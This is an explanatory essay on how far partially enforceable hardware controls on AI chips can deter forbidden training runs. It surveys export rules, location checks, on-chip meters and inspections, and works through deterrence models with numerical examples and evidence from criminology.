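# How much partial enforcement buys when hardware controls on AI compute can be evaded

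## What are hardware compute controls, and what does partial enforcement mean?

Hardware compute controls are rules and devices that limit or reveal who has AI chips, where the chips are, or what they compute. Governments already use the rules, mainly to limit exports. Most of the devices exist only as designs, though software that checks a chip's location already exists. Both are meant to prevent dangerous training runs, meaning runs that break a legal or agreed limit or produce a model that could cause severe harm.

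All of these controls can be evaded. Smugglers move chips across borders, owners can tamper with devices, and developers can rent machines that the rules don't cover. Partial enforcement catches or stops some violations, or makes them more expensive, without preventing all of them. Its value depends on who the violator is and how much computing they need.

### From one FLOP to a training run

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model works through data. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The size of a training run is its total number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds*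 that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP for a large model would keep a single A100 busy for about a thousand years. To finish in ten weeks, a developer needs at least 5,300 A100s, and in practice more, because chips in a big run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Developers also own chips of different ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the A100's successor. An H100 runs at roughly 990 trillion operations a second in the same number format, so an A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

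Developers pay for such runs because model performance has improved fairly regularly as compute, data and parameters grow together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, estimate that GPT-4 used about a million times as much compute as the first GPT model of 2018, and say that leading developers use more than 100,000 H100s. The chips have to exchange results over very fast links while they work, so a warehouse of ordinary computers can't replace them.

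### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in FLOP, above which legal duties or limits apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

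Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code, and using less compute to stay under the threshold generally makes the model less capable. They also concede that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the models that lawmakers had in mind.

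A threshold also depends on developers reporting their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify those reports. Hardware controls are one proposed way to provide that verification.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another and send it abroad in minutes. Ansari lists three properties that set compute apart from them: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A big training run is detectable because it needs a building full of machines that draws a lot of power and gives off heat. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, and a chip in one data centre is not in another. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and use the count and running time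 to calculate an upper limit on FLOP.

The supply chain also helps because it depends on a handful of companies. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML, which supplies key machinery. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a rule aimed at those chips leaves nearly all of the electronics trade unaffected.

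The comparison with nuclear material, common in this literature, holds only in part. Ansari notes that border sensors can detect uranium because it is radioactive, whereas an AI chip in a shipping container emits nothing that would reveal it. The trained model is a file, so a control on chips has to work before the training run ends. The concentration of chipmaking may not last, since China is spending heavily to build its own industry.

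### Four families of control

Rules on who may buy chips have the longest record. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, which means moving controlled chips from an approved buyer or place to a forbidden one. It also covers renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. A client note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the cut-off as 12,000,000 units of "total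 processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s, which, running continuously at full rated speed, would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to reach 10²⁶.

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Typically, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Chip registries, which would record each chip's serial number and owner over its lifetime, are also part of this category. On 30 November, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its location-checking software, which already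 monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In Congress, the Chip Security Act would make location tracking or inventory monitoring compulsory for advanced chips shipped abroad. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both houses had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The bill's text came out four days later and included chip-tracking requirements, but the House had not yet voted on it, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

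Meters and licences built into chips would go further and act on the computing itself. A meter counts the FLOP that a chip performs. Under a scheme called offline licensing, the chip needs a valid digital licence to run, uses up the licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Another proposal limits fast connections to a fixed group of chips, so that nobody can join thousands of them into one training cluster. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but its makers built them for debugging and the chip's own control software can access them. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and a further 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. No government-grade version of these mechanisms exists yet, and states that import chips have reason to object to hardware that a foreign government can switch off.

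Inspection of data centres is the most conventional of the four. Inspectors visit the building, count the chips, read the logs and compare their findings with the operator's declaration. Between visits, officials can remotely monitor electricity use, infrared images and cloud companies' billing records. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but only on cooperative users. Nobody has tested them systematically against people who try to disguise the work. Visits also take a lot of labour. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits as one way to comply, but Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, makes the fair point in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic need not mean unannounced, and an owner with advance notice can move things. No treaty yet gives international inspectors a right to enter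 AI data centres.

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineering work remains but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means that nobody has a clear path to building it. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, not an expert survey, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Several mechanisms appear more than once because a simple version is ready but a robust one is not.

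| Family | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires R&D or speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may buy or rent chips | Export controls; refusal of service by cloud companies; reporting above a compute threshold | Identity checks on cloud customers; wider controls on chipmaking | None |
| Where chips are | Analysis of trade data | Location checks by software; chip registries | Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware |
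| What chips may do | None | Remote checks of a chip's integrity that build on commercial features | FLOP meters; hardware licences; off-switches; limits on links between chips; joint approval by several governments |
| What data centres are doing | On-site inspection; power monitoring; cloud records; classifiers for cooperative users | Classifiers that withstand deliberate disguise | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |

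Nvidia's tool has made the rating for software location checks out of date, at least in cooperative settings, but the other ratings still fit the current news. So the mechanisms that are ready mostly show who holds chips or restrict their sale, while those that would constrain a chip a violator already has are years away.

### How a control fails

There are four general ways around these controls. The simplest is diversion, in which the chip leaves the legal channel. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why rules on who can buy chips are prone to diversion. Exporters check customers against an official list of banned organisations. Someone can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add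 it to the list.

A violator can also defeat the device, for instance by altering the software that reports a chip's location or by physically interfering with the chip. This matters most for controls inside the chip, because the violator owns the hardware and can work on it in private. Designers therefore make devices tamper-resistant, so interference is difficult and expensive, or tamper-evident, so it leaves traces an inspector can find.

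A developer can also keep a training run below the level that anyone monitors. It might divide the work among several providers so that none sees enough to report, which Ansari compares to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Or it might copy the abilities of a large model into a smaller one whose own training falls under the threshold. The November export rule counts linked data centres together, so dividing a job between connected sites does not evade it.

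Finally, the compute may come from a source the rule does not cover. Until November 2026, remote rental was the most obvious example, because US rules restricted selling a chip to a Chinese company more clearly than renting it time on that chip in a third country. Chips from China's own factories remain outside American control. A rule that binds cloud companies does not cover a developer who owns the machines, and a rule about training does not cover the extra capability developers now get by using more compute when a model answers.

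Better locks on chips don't prevent a run that uses other chips, and even a perfect export ban wouldn't stop a domestic developer from under-reporting. A single "evasion rate" for hardware controls is therefore unclear unless the source specifies which form of evasion it measures.

### Commercial firms, non-state groups and states

Ansari argues that how tamper-proof a control is depends on who is attacking it. Commercial firms, which want to save licence fees or avoid reporting, mostly look for weak points in software or arrange their work to escape notice. Existing techniques such as signed control software can, in principle, deal with much of that. Well-funded non-state groups, working from places with lax authorities, can also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and modify it.

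Even a state has to do this chip by chip, though, which Ansari considers economically implausible across thousands of chips. The larger worry with states is a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, which would be present in every chip of a production run. Ansari concludes that protection should make cheating more expensive than complying for firms and non-state groups, and should leave evidence when the cheater is a state.

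Penalties also affect these categories differently. A company can lose assets and export privileges, and its executives can go to prison. A clandestine group has much less to lose in court, but it also has less money and fewer places to put a large cluster. A state can absorb fines on its front companies, so the punishments that matter to it are diplomatic, economic or military. In practice the categories overlap, since a trading firm that smuggles chips for profit may be supplying a state-backed laboratory. The prospect of prison might stop the firm's owner, while the laboratory looks for another supplier.

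### What a leaky control can still do

If a group wants 10,000 H100-equivalents for a forbidden run, a control it can evade may still deter it, raise its costs, reduce the amount of compute it gets, or give others warning.

The control deters if the group gives up before trying. That decision depends on certainty, the probability that a violator gets caught and faces consequences, and severity, the size of the penalty. Deterrence is the hardest of the four benefits to measure because nobody records the runs that developers decide against.

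Partial enforcement raises the cost if the group still gets all 10,000 chips but pays black-market prices, waits an extra year or has to run the chips inefficiently to stay hidden. The hiding cost is the total of this extra money, delay and lost performance. Doubling the price may stop a small group but have little effect on a national budget.

Partial enforcement reduces the quantity of chips if a group that wanted 10,000 ends up with 4,000. The same run then takes two and a half times as long, which may be decisive in a race but of little use against a patient violator.

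Partial enforcement gives warning if the group gets its chips but a government finds out. The warning is more useful the earlier it comes. Interception means catching a violation early enough to deny the violator the gain. A government that learns in March that chips crossed a border in January may still stop a training run that would finish in June. If it learns in July, it can punish the group and prepare for what the new model makes possible, but the model is already a file that others can copy.

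One control can do well on some of these and badly on others. A location check gives officials warning of smuggling but doesn't reduce it if nobody follows up. An export ban can cut the number of chips that reach a country while leaving officials with little information about where the smuggled ones went.

Leaky controls also have drawbacks. CNAS warns that broad export rules push foreign companies to drop American suppliers, which weakens the leverage the rules depend on. Ansari worries that leaky controls create a false sense of security that delays better tools, and cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while very loose ones let evasion continue.

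## When does a chance of being caught deter?

Theories of deterrence start with whether a violation is worthwhile to the violator. The standard account comes from economics. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 article) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from putting the same time and resources into something else. This explains crime by the different benefits and costs that criminals face, without assuming they have a special psychology.

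Applying the idea to a forbidden training run takes four quantities. G is the gain from the run compared with obeying the rules. H is the cost of hiding the run, which the violator pays whether or not it is caught. F is the penalty in money, and p is the probability of punishment. Becker's formula has no separate term for hiding, but it is easy to subtract one.

### Keeping the gain or losing it

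In Becker's formula, a convicted offender pays the penalty but keeps the proceeds. On average, then, the violation is worth G − H − pF. It pays when G is greater than H + pF, so deterrence requires

p ≥ (G − H) / F

Interception changes the sum. A violator whom the authorities stop in time has already paid to hide, then pays the penalty, and gets nothing in return. The gain arrives only with probability 1 − p, so the violation is worth (1 − p)G − H − pF, and deterrence requires

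p ≥ (G − H) / (G + F)

Suppose the run is worth $100 million to the violator and hiding it costs $10 million, so G is 100 and H is 10. The table gives the lowest probability of being caught that deters the violator.

| Penalty F | Violator keeps the gain | Interception removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | 0.90 |
| 50 | Impossible | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

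With a penalty of 50, even certain punishment does not deter a violator who keeps the gain, because 100 − 10 − 50 still leaves a profit of 40. If being caught also means losing the gain, a 60% chance of interception deters the same violator. The two columns nearly match when penalties are very large, so stopping a violation early matters most when the available penalties are small. Raising the hiding cost makes deterrence easier in every row. If H goes from 10 to 40, a penalty of 200 deters at a probability of 0.30 without interception and 0.20 with it.

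These probabilities are harder to reach than they look. In *Deterrence*, Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of several conditional probabilities, such as those of arrest and of conviction given arrest. For a hidden AI cluster, a monitor has to notice something, investigators have to work out who is responsible, and a government has to act. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 70% and 60%, p is only 0.34. At a penalty of 200, that deters only if the authorities act before the run ends.

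### Why a finished model makes timing so important

A trained model is much harder to confiscate after the fact than a smuggler's drug money or a cartel's profits. A judge can order a company to delete the file, but proving that no copy exists elsewhere is very hard. A government that discovers the training run late can still seize the chips or stop the company from buying more. This adds to F and limits what the violator can do next, but it doesn't remove G.

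Real enforcement would catch some violators early and others late. If s is the share of catches that come in time, the required probability of being caught is (G − H) / (sG + F). When half of catches come in time, the required probability is 0.36 for a penalty of 200, which is close to the figure for full interception, and 0.90 for a penalty of 50.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, lists an inspector's aims in a similar order: deter the violation and, failing that, detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. How quickly the inspector must detect a violation depends on the length of the training run. If each month of training carries an independent 10% chance of discovery, a four-month run has a 34% chance of being stopped and a ten-month run has a 65% chance.

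Chip shortages therefore also help deterrence by giving monitors more time, even against a patient violator. If the violator gets only 4,000 of the 10,000 chips it wanted, a four-month run takes ten months. With a penalty of 50, the chance of interception has to reach 60% to deter, so the same monthly monitoring goes from too weak over four months to just strong enough over ten. This calculation ignores discovery after the run has ended, which would add some deterrence in both cases.

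### Rare but heavy penalties

Catching people is expensive, while writing a larger fine into law costs almost nothing, which is a reason to lower p and raise F. For a violator who keeps the gain and cares only about the average outcome, a 45% chance of losing 200 is as bad as a 1% chance of losing 9,000. Becker showed that if all offenders think this way, society minimises its total losses by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and making the punishment heavy enough to compensate. The economist Gordon Tullock, quoted in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

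Becker himself gave reasons to doubt that this works in practice. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very heavy, so raising F lowers p. Governments could behave the same way towards each other. If the only penalty for a treaty violation is to cut an ally off from all advanced chips, officials have a motive to decide that the evidence is unclear.

A fine is also limited by the violator's assets. If a company worth $300 million is fined $9 billion, it can lose only $300 million. At a 1% chance of conviction, the fine costs it $3 million on average, against a net gain of $90 million. The chance of conviction has to be at least 30% to deter the company, so the state can't avoid paying for detection. A shell company has practically nothing to lose, and prison only helps if the state can reach the people behind it. Interception still works on such a company, but with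 no penalty it has to succeed 90% of the time.

A company near collapse is even harder to deter. If its managers believe that a rival will take the whole market unless they cheat, a fine that bankrupts them is no worse than what they expect from obeying the law. The same may hold for a government that thinks its survival depends on an AI race, though that conclusion rests mostly on the estimate of G.

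Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker proved that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of being caught than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty. Those who dislike risk respond more to the penalty, and those who are neutral respond equally to both. A cautious compliance department might take a 1% chance of ruin very seriously, but a gambler probably won't.

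Nagin's review of the evidence finds that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment, and Becker read similar findings as a sign that offenders like risk. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that this doesn't follow if offenders can lose what they gained. For example, a violator who gains 100 and faces a fine of 50 loses 150 when caught, or 60 on average if the chance of interception is 40%. Raising that chance by a tenth, to 44%, increases the average loss to 66, while raising the fine by a tenth, to 55, increases it only to 62. A risk-neutral violator therefore responds three times as strongly to certainty in this example, because a higher chance of interception makes losing the gain more likely as well as paying the fine.

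Heavy penalties for minor offences can also weaken the deterrent against worse ones. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars, and so might as well take 5,000. Economists call the additional deterrent against a worse offence marginal deterrence, and it disappears when every offence carries the maximum penalty.

Suppose a small illegal run gains 40 and a large, more dangerous one gains 100. Each costs 10 to hide and carries a 25% chance of a penalty of 200, which is 50 on average. The small run loses 20 and the large one earns 40, so under this law a determined violator would choose the large run. Lowering the penalty for small violations wouldn't change that, because even with no penalty the small run earns only 30. To deter the large run, the state has to raise its penalty to at least 360 or the chance of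 catching it to at least 45%. If the violator has only 300 to lose, a higher penalty isn't enough, because the expected loss is at most 75 and the large run still earns 15. The state therefore needs better detection for the worst violations. Stigler thought states already pursue larger crimes more tenaciously.

### False alarms and the option of staying out

Enforcement also punishes some people who did nothing wrong. A location check can fail because of a network fault, and an inspector can mistake a large scientific simulation for AI training. Let e be the probability that a firm that follows the rules suffers the penalty anyway. Obeying then costs eF on average, and the comparison with cheating changes. If cheaters keep their gain, deterrence requires

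p ≥ (G − H) / F + e

With a penalty of 200, a 5% rate of wrongful punishment raises the required probability of detection from 0.45 to 0.50, because each percentage point of wrongful punishment cancels a point of detection. Stigler likewise observed that when ordinary courts convict innocent people, they encourage crime, because staying innocent brings less protection.

Some firms and states can also stay outside the scheme. A foreign buyer may find another chip supplier, and a government can decline to sign a treaty. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* is a 2026 draft that the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on AI-assisted writing. It has no value as evidence, but its algebra is correct and covers this situation. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and cheat, or stay out and get zero. Membership has a value V, perhaps from access to chips or markets,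 and following the rules costs C. An honest member therefore gets V − C − eF. Here G covers only the extra gain from cheating, and the cheater also saves C.

The fine must now be larger than (G + C − H) / (p − e) to stop members from cheating, and smaller than (V − C) / e to stop honest members from leaving. In the draft's made-up example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, in units that could be billions of euros. Cheaters face a 50% chance of the penalty (p) and honest members a 6% chance (e), so any fine between 1.02 and 4.67 works.

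More false alarms narrow this range from both ends. If honest members face a 12% chance of punishment, the fine has to lie between 1.18 and 2.33. At about 19%, no fine keeps developers both in the scheme and honest. Together, the two conditions imply that, for these values, a workable fine exists only if cheaters are more than 2.6 times as likely as honest members to be punished. Becker's combination of rare detection and huge fines can meet that condition only if false alarms are rare too. A scheme that catches 1% of cheaters and wrongly punishes 0.5% of honest members fails at any fine.

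The draft also assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the scheme covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. In the example, with a fine of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if coverage exceeds 36%. Doubling the rate of wrongful punishment raises that threshold to 47%. A scheme close to the threshold could collapse, since each developer who leaves makes staying less valuable for the others. The draft doesn't model this and considers only one developer making one decision.

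### How small risks add up

A violator who needs thousands of chips takes a small risk with each one. Stigler gives the probability of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, where d is the probability of detecting each offence. If each smuggled chip had an independent 0.1% chance of being noticed, perhaps during a customs check or because a location test fails, the probability that at least one chip in 1,000 is noticed would be about 63%.

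| Smuggled chips | Chance that somebody notices at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 357 | 30% |
| 598 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A check that detects only one diverted chip in 1,000 will rarely catch a buyer who wants 100 chips, but it will almost always produce a lead on a cluster of 5,000. Even a weak check can therefore be useful for a policy aimed at large training runs.

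After getting a lead, officials still have to connect the one chip to the other 4,999 and act on it. If they manage that half the time, p, the chance of being caught, is about 0.50 for a cluster of 5,000, and a larger cluster hardly raises it.

The risk of being caught also depends on the number of attempts, and Stigler noted that this gives criminals a strong reason to make few attempts for very large sums. If a smuggler sends 5,000 chips in ten shipments, and each shipment has a 5% chance of a search that finds the chips, the chance of being caught at least once is about 40%. It would be the same if each shipment held twice as many chips.

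All of these figures assume that chips escape detection independently of one another. A trick that works on every chip breaks this assumption. If a violator can make any chip report a false location, 5,000 chips are as safe from location checks as one. Let c be the probability that the violator has such a trick. The chance of detection becomes (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ), which cannot exceed 1 − c. If c is 50%, the chance of detection stays below 50% however many chips are in the cluster. If c is 90%, it stays below 10%.

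The same average detection rate per chip can mean very different risks for a whole cluster. If each chip independently has a 0.1% chance of being detected, a violator with 5,000 chips will almost certainly be caught. But if the smuggling method fails completely once in 1,000 operations, the risk for 5,000 chips smuggled in one operation is also 0.1%. Scaling a per-chip rate up to a cluster therefore requires a reason to think the risks are independent.

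Using checks that fail for different reasons restores some of the protection. If a violator has a 50% chance of defeating the location software and a separate 50% chance of disguising the cluster's electricity use, the chance of doing both is 25%. This gain also depends on the checks failing independently, so it disappears if one corrupt official can falsify both sets of records.

False alarms also accumulate with the number of chips. Suppose an honestly held chip has a 0.01% chance of triggering an alarm, a tenth of the chance for a smuggled chip. An honest operator with 5,000 chips then has a 39% chance of at least one alarm, and one with 100,000 chips is almost certain to have several. If a single alarm led to punishment, a smuggler with 5,000 chips would be only about 2.5 times as likely to be punished as an honest operator with the same number, just short of the 2.6 times needed in the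 LessWrong example.

The inspector can respond by demanding more evidence. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which the tester has to balance missed violations against false accusations. Here, acting only after three or more alarms would catch the smuggler 88% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest operator 1.4% of the time. The ratio between these rates rises from 2.5 to about 60, with a modest loss of detection. For large clusters, an imprecise signal on each chip can still support a fairly reliable judgement about the owner, again provided that no single cause sets off or silences all the alarms together. A data centre that lost its network connection, for example, would set off all of them.

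### When both sides anticipate each other

So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors adjust their choices to what violators do. Police patrol less when nobody speeds, for example, whereas rain is no less likely when people stay at home. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who finds a footprint and realises that he is not alone.

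An inspection game models this situation: a data centre operator chooses whether to violate the rules, and at the same time an inspector chooses whether to check. This example keeps the earlier numbers for the operator, with G at 100, H at 10 and F at 200, and assumes that a check always catches a violation in time. A check costs the inspector 10, and a violation that goes through costs the inspector 200. Each cell gives the operator's result and then the inspector's.

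| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator violates | −210, −10 | 90, −200 |
| Operator complies | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the operator complies. If the operator always complies, checking wastes money, so the inspector stops. The operator then gains by violating, which gives the inspector a reason to start checking again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts with a certain probability and neither can do better by changing its own.

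To find the equilibrium, let q be the probability of a check and v the probability of a violation. The inspector has to check just often enough that the operator gains nothing by violating, so 90(1 − q) − 210q = 0, and q is 0.30, the same as the earlier interception threshold. The operator has to violate just often enough that the expected benefit of a check equals its cost, so 200v = 10, and v is 0.05. In equilibrium 5% of operators cheat, but the model doesn't determine which ones.

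The 5% violation rate does not depend on the penalty. If F rises from 200 to 500, the inspector needs to check only 15% of the time instead of 30%, and the operator still violates 5% of the time. Tsebelis proved that this holds for every game with this structure. A heavier penalty reduces violations only until the inspectors notice and check less often. Rewarding compliance, for example by giving honest operators cheaper legal access to chips, also reduces the number of checks without changing the violation rate. The result drew a lot of criticism, but Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's critique had survived it.

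In this game, the violation rate equals the cost of a check divided by the harm the inspector suffers from a missed violation. If that harm is 200, cutting the cost of a check from 10 to 2 lowers the rate from 5% to 1%. Cheaper inspection technology therefore reduces cheating more here than tougher laws do. The rate also falls if the inspector cares more about missed violations.

The 5% violation rate can arise even if no operator chooses at random. Each may know its own gain from cheating better than the inspector does, and the few with the most to gain may be the ones who cheat. The inspector faces the same 5% rate either way. Among 20 operators, that means one violation per round of inspections on average and a 64% chance of at least one. A tax office can tolerate that, but it is too high for a government that wants to prevent even a single dangerous training run.

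Deterrence is harder when checks miss violations. If a check finds a violation only half the time, the inspector has to check 60% of the time instead of 30%, and the violation rate doubles to 10%. If it finds a violation only a quarter of the time, even constant checking doesn't deter, because the operator still makes an average profit of 15 by violating. In this example, a check has to find at least 30% of violations for any amount of checking to deter, though constant checks that find only a quarter may still stop that share of the runs.

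The 5% also depends on the inspector deciding each time whether a check is worth the money. A government does better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose a law requires a 31% chance of a check at every site in every round, regardless of what inspectors expect to find. Violating then loses money on average, so a calculating operator complies. The inspections cost an average of 3.1 per site, compared with a total loss of 10 from checks and missed violations in the equilibrium without this commitment. Larger penalties also become useful again, since a fine of 500 lowers the inspection rate needed for deterrence to just above 15%.

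The promise is hard to keep because several years of inspections that find nothing make the agency's budget look like waste. If checks then fall below 30%, the violations come back. Treaty quotas make such a drop less likely, and so do automatic software checks, because officials don't have to justify each one.

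## Does certainty of punishment deter more than severity?

Offenders mostly respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. After reviewing decades of research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin judged the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent" than the evidence for severity, as many earlier reviewers had. The simplest deterrence formula misses this difference because it gives doubling the chance of punishment the same effect as doubling the penalty.

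Nagin also narrowed the claim about certainty to the chance of getting caught, which is what almost all the research covers. The research shows that people respond to that chance, but it doesn't show that they respond to a higher chance of conviction after an arrest, or of prison after a conviction. If this finding carries over to chips, the best-supported way to deter smugglers is to get better at noticing and tracing them.

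One reason may be that getting caught does harm before any court is involved. Nagin points to the reaction of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, which an arrest alone can trigger and which can be worse than the sentence. A chip dealer whose bank and suppliers drop it after a raid is in a similar position.

### Police on the street

The effect of policing on crime is hard to measure because cities with a lot of crime hire a lot of police. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a survey in which 18 of 22 papers found either no relationship between police and crime or more crime where there were more police. Researchers therefore look for changes in policing that are unrelated to the crime rate.

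On 18 July 1994, terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted round-the-clock guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions across the country. Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected police records of car thefts from April to December on 876 city blocks, 37 of which contained a guarded building. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75% relative to blocks more than two blocks away from any guard, but there was no effect even one block away. Arresting more thieves would have reduced thefts everywhere, so they attributed the fall to deterrence.

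Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in a re-examination also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, doubted this. A thief who sees a guard can walk around the corner, and the government had also restricted parking outside the protected buildings, which left fewer cars to steal. They separated unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guard from those farther away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same record of earlier thefts. Thefts rose on the nearby blocks relative to the guarded ones, while the guarded and distant blocks looked the same. This pattern would be expected if the guards mainly moved the thefts, but Donohue and colleagues concluded that the data were too thin for a firm answer.

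Studies of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates patrols on the few addresses where most crime happens, also support the case for certainty. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. None found much displacement to the surrounding streets. The effects were smaller than in Buenos Aires. In the first randomised experiment, roughly doubling the patrols cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

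Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops an offence before it starts. The evidence that they deter by arresting people afterwards is much weaker. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not help catch offenders, probably because most people call well after the event. The effect of police also depends on the type of crime. When German occupiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud was less affected.

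Chip smuggling is much closer to fraud than to robbery, since it relies on false declarations and shell companies. The police studies are therefore most relevant to visible checks that a shipment must pass, and less so to investigations that begin two years later. There is also a serious risk that stricter checks in one transit country would push the trade into the next, which would look like a success in the first country's figures.

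### Longer sentences

Under California's three-strikes law, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies ("strikes") face 25 years to life for a third felony. Nagin reviews a 2007 study in which Helland and Tabarrok compared offenders who had two strikes with offenders who had one strike and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served, so the main difference was the sentence they would face for another felony. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes.

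That effect of severity is real, but small for such a large increase in punishment. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that keeping people in prison for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

Other studies find even less deterrence. In Florida, penalties become much harsher when offenders turn eighteen and their cases move to the adult courts. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) used arrest records to look for a sudden drop in offending at that age. It found a fall of about 2% in the odds of offending, too small to distinguish from zero, and could rule out a fall of 11% or more. Adult courts are also more likely to punish offenders at all, so this result is evidence against the claim that certainty of punishment deters, though not against Nagin's narrower claim about getting caught.

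Nagin's explanation is that longer sentences have diminishing returns. The first weeks in prison deter a good deal, but adding five years to a 20-year sentence deters very little more. The US National Institute of Justice likewise accepts in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that short sentences may deter and that lengthening already long ones has at best a very modest effect.

Severe punishment can also make offenders more dangerous. Marvell and Moody (2001) compared states over time and found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They think a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid identification. Comparisons between states can mislead, and 23–29% is a large increase to attribute to a few criminals. But the general worry is sensible, because a heavier penalty gives offenders reason to do more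 to avoid being caught.

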